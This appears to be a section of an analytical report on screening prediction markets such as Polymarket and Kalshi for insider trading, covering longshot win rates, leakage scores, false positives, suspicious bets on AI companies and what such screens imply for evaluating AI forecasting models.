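Another approach is to look for types of markets where unlikely bets win more often than their prices imply. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) defines a longshot as a purchase of at least $2,500 within an hour at 35 cents or less. The nonprofit found 66,425 longshots in markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Overall, 14% won. In markets on military action, 52% won, although their prices implied at most a 35% chance.

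That gap is too large for the usual pricing biases to explain. Kalshi traders tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, so longshots win less often than their prices imply, and the win rate for elections was only 23.5%. However, there were far fewer independent events than bets. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, eight wallets placed winning longshot bets in three markets that differed only in the deadline for a strike. They made $1.8 million in total, but all the bets depended on one attack. Longshots also did well in the 2024 US election, because the market had underestimated Donald Trump's chances.

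Timing adds to the suspicion. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of six two-hour periods. But the Collective counted back from when Polymarket resolved each market, which can be some time after the event. Unless it removed bets placed after the event, as it did in its case study of the 2025 strike, some of the winners may have been acting on public news.

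The Collective also found that in markets on elections and other contests that the public decides, where inside information should be rare, 11% of wallets won at least 90% of their longshot bets. In markets whose outcome depends on a small group, such as a military command or a central bank, 18% did. If luck and ordinary skill produce 11% in both kinds of market, they would explain about three-fifths of the near-perfect wallets in the second kind. The comparison is rough, because a wallet that made only one longshot bet and won it also counts as near-perfect.

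### What each screen can establish

Nechepurenko argues that these methods test for different things, so ranking them makes little sense. The skill test can show that an account has repeatedly chosen the right side, and the rule for new accounts shows that someone behaved as an insider might, but neither shows what the person knew.

Nechepurenko's own method measures how much of a price change happened before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines the leakage score as

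(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and pays $1, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because half of the price change came before the news. A high score could mean that insiders were buying, but good analysts can also push a price toward the right answer.

The score is seldom usable. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news changed. It worked for one of 32 markets with documented suspicions of insider trading. Many of the others depended on ambiguous words such as "strike" or "custody", so it wasn't clear which moment counted as the event.

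| Method | What it examines | What it found | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signals | One wallet in one market | 210,718 pairs | Confidence, wealth, good analysis, luck |
| Sign randomization | An account's whole history | 3.14% skilled | Any lasting advantage, public or private |
| New-account rule | One account in one event | 1,950 accounts | Newcomers who won once and left |
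| Longshots | A category of market | 52% wins in military markets | Prices that were wrong for public reasons |
| Leakage score | The price in one market | 88 markets with a score | Rumors, good analysis |

Price changes can also show where informed traders are active without identifying them. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trading moved prices more in single-name markets (roughly, those about one person or company) than in broader ones. An evaluator could use this to choose questions where private information is likely to matter.

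### False positives without an answer key

Nobody knows how many of the 1,950 flagged accounts belonged to insiders. Nechepurenko lists several innocent explanations, including people who joined during a big news story and never came back, accounts opened to collect promotional rewards, and traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. About 500,000 accounts in the study were lucky winners, and if 0.4% of them happened to fit the pattern, they would make up the whole list.

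The flagged accounts' trades strongly predicted how events turned out (t-statistic of 8.65), which Nechepurenko takes as a sign that the rule catches real insiders. This is weak evidence because the rule only flags accounts that made at least $1,000, and accounts selected for winning their bets will always seem to have predicted the results.

The June version of the paper changed the criteria to include the strength of an account's record and whether it kept buying regardless of price. The number of likely insiders fell to 967. They accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits, and traded in 6% of markets. Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading on Polymarket is sporadic. But the count halved because the definition changed, and an insider who made smaller bets from an old account could go undetected under both definitions.

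Screens for insider trading can also miss insiders. In a follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for wallets that bet on few markets and few topics and won more than 75% of their longshots. It found 556, which it called Orcas, and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, the Collective again counted only longshot bets that reached $2,500 within an hour, so it would have missed an insider who bought in smaller amounts over several days.

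Copying makes it harder to identify private information from trading records. Around major military events, the Orcas bet first, and larger traders and automated accounts followed. The followers took most of the total profit. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach mentions a bot that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by copying suspected insiders. An AI trading agent could do the same using only the public record of trades. Its bets would be well timed and concentrated on military secrets, even though it had never seen any. An evaluator would need the agent's logs to discover that it had been copying another wallet's trades.

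The term "nonpublic information" can blur the distinction between having private information and reasoning better from public facts. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts applies it to the detailed models that some traders built of the 2024 election, because the rest of the world didn't have them. But a trader can build such a model from public polls and past results. If an AI system did this, there would be no need to look for a leak.

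To establish that a trader had private information, investigators need evidence from outside the market. According to Mitts, Van Dyke was easy to trace because of a personal email address. The Collective tried to follow the Orcas' money but often reached a company that pools thousands of customers' funds, and tracing the money further would have required a subpoena. Macey and Enriques point out that even when prosecutors know who the trader is, they must also show that the trader broke a duty to keep the information confidential, which trading data can't show.

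### Bets on AI companies

Some suspicious bets concern AI developers. OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 over trading on prediction markets. A separate screen flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events, including product launches. That is fewer than 1.3 positions per wallet, which is consistent with people who each traded on one secret and left, but also with fans who each made a lucky guess. Dubach describes other accounts that were unusually good at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, at least one of which bet only on those dates.

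*Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026) describes the charges brought in May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee living in Switzerland. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo used confidential company information to trade contracts on Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Macey and Enriques put the alleged profit at roughly $1.2 million.

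These cases show what staff know. People at OpenAI decide when to release a product, and an employee can learn the date from a meeting or a calendar that the model may not have access to. A suspicious bet on a launch therefore isn't evidence that the company's AI could have predicted it.

Staff trading still affects any test of a model on its developer's own products. Suppose a launch has a 30% chance based on public information, but employees know that it will happen and push the price up to 70%. If a model with access to the launch plan forecasts 95%, their trading cuts its edge over the market from about 0.49 to about 0.09 in Brier score. A model that has no private information and just copies the price will seem surprisingly well informed compared with outside experts.

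### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. This is about the closest thing in the public record to a natural experiment on hidden AI knowledge, because AI helped find something important, a small group kept it private for a time, and the news then moved a price.

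If people in that group had traded on the secret, Bitcoin might have started falling before the public had a reason to sell. There are no documented suspicious trades or unexplained price falls ahead of the news. This is weak evidence that nobody traded on the secret, because by December 5 there had been almost no time to look. After the attack on Iran and the capture of Maduro, researchers took weeks or months to publish their analyses.

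The dates also make a search difficult. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptographic standards. Anyone who sold Bitcoin between then and December 5 could have been reacting to that public warning. Only earlier trades would be suspicious, and the companies haven't said when they made their discoveries, so an investigator wouldn't know how far back to look. Officials in the US and Britain also knew about the discoveries, as did company staff.

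Bitcoin's ordinary price swings could hide a lot of insider selling. If the price typically moves by 2.5% a day, random movements over ten days would typically add up to about 8% (2.5 × √10). If insiders had pushed the price down by 3% in that time, nobody could tell from the price alone. An investigator would do better to look for new accounts that made large bets against Bitcoin and then closed, although bets through a big exchange don't leave a public record like Polymarket's.

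The fall in price doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are, either. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The price therefore reflected traders' guesses about whether Bitcoin was at risk.

A forecasting test might have missed this knowledge completely. A model that finds a weakness in one session has no record of it in the next, unless someone saves the result or trains the model on it. A fresh copy might have given the same answer as everyone else when asked whether researchers would soon announce a weakness in widely used cryptography, even though it could have found the weakness again if someone had set it to work on the mathematics.
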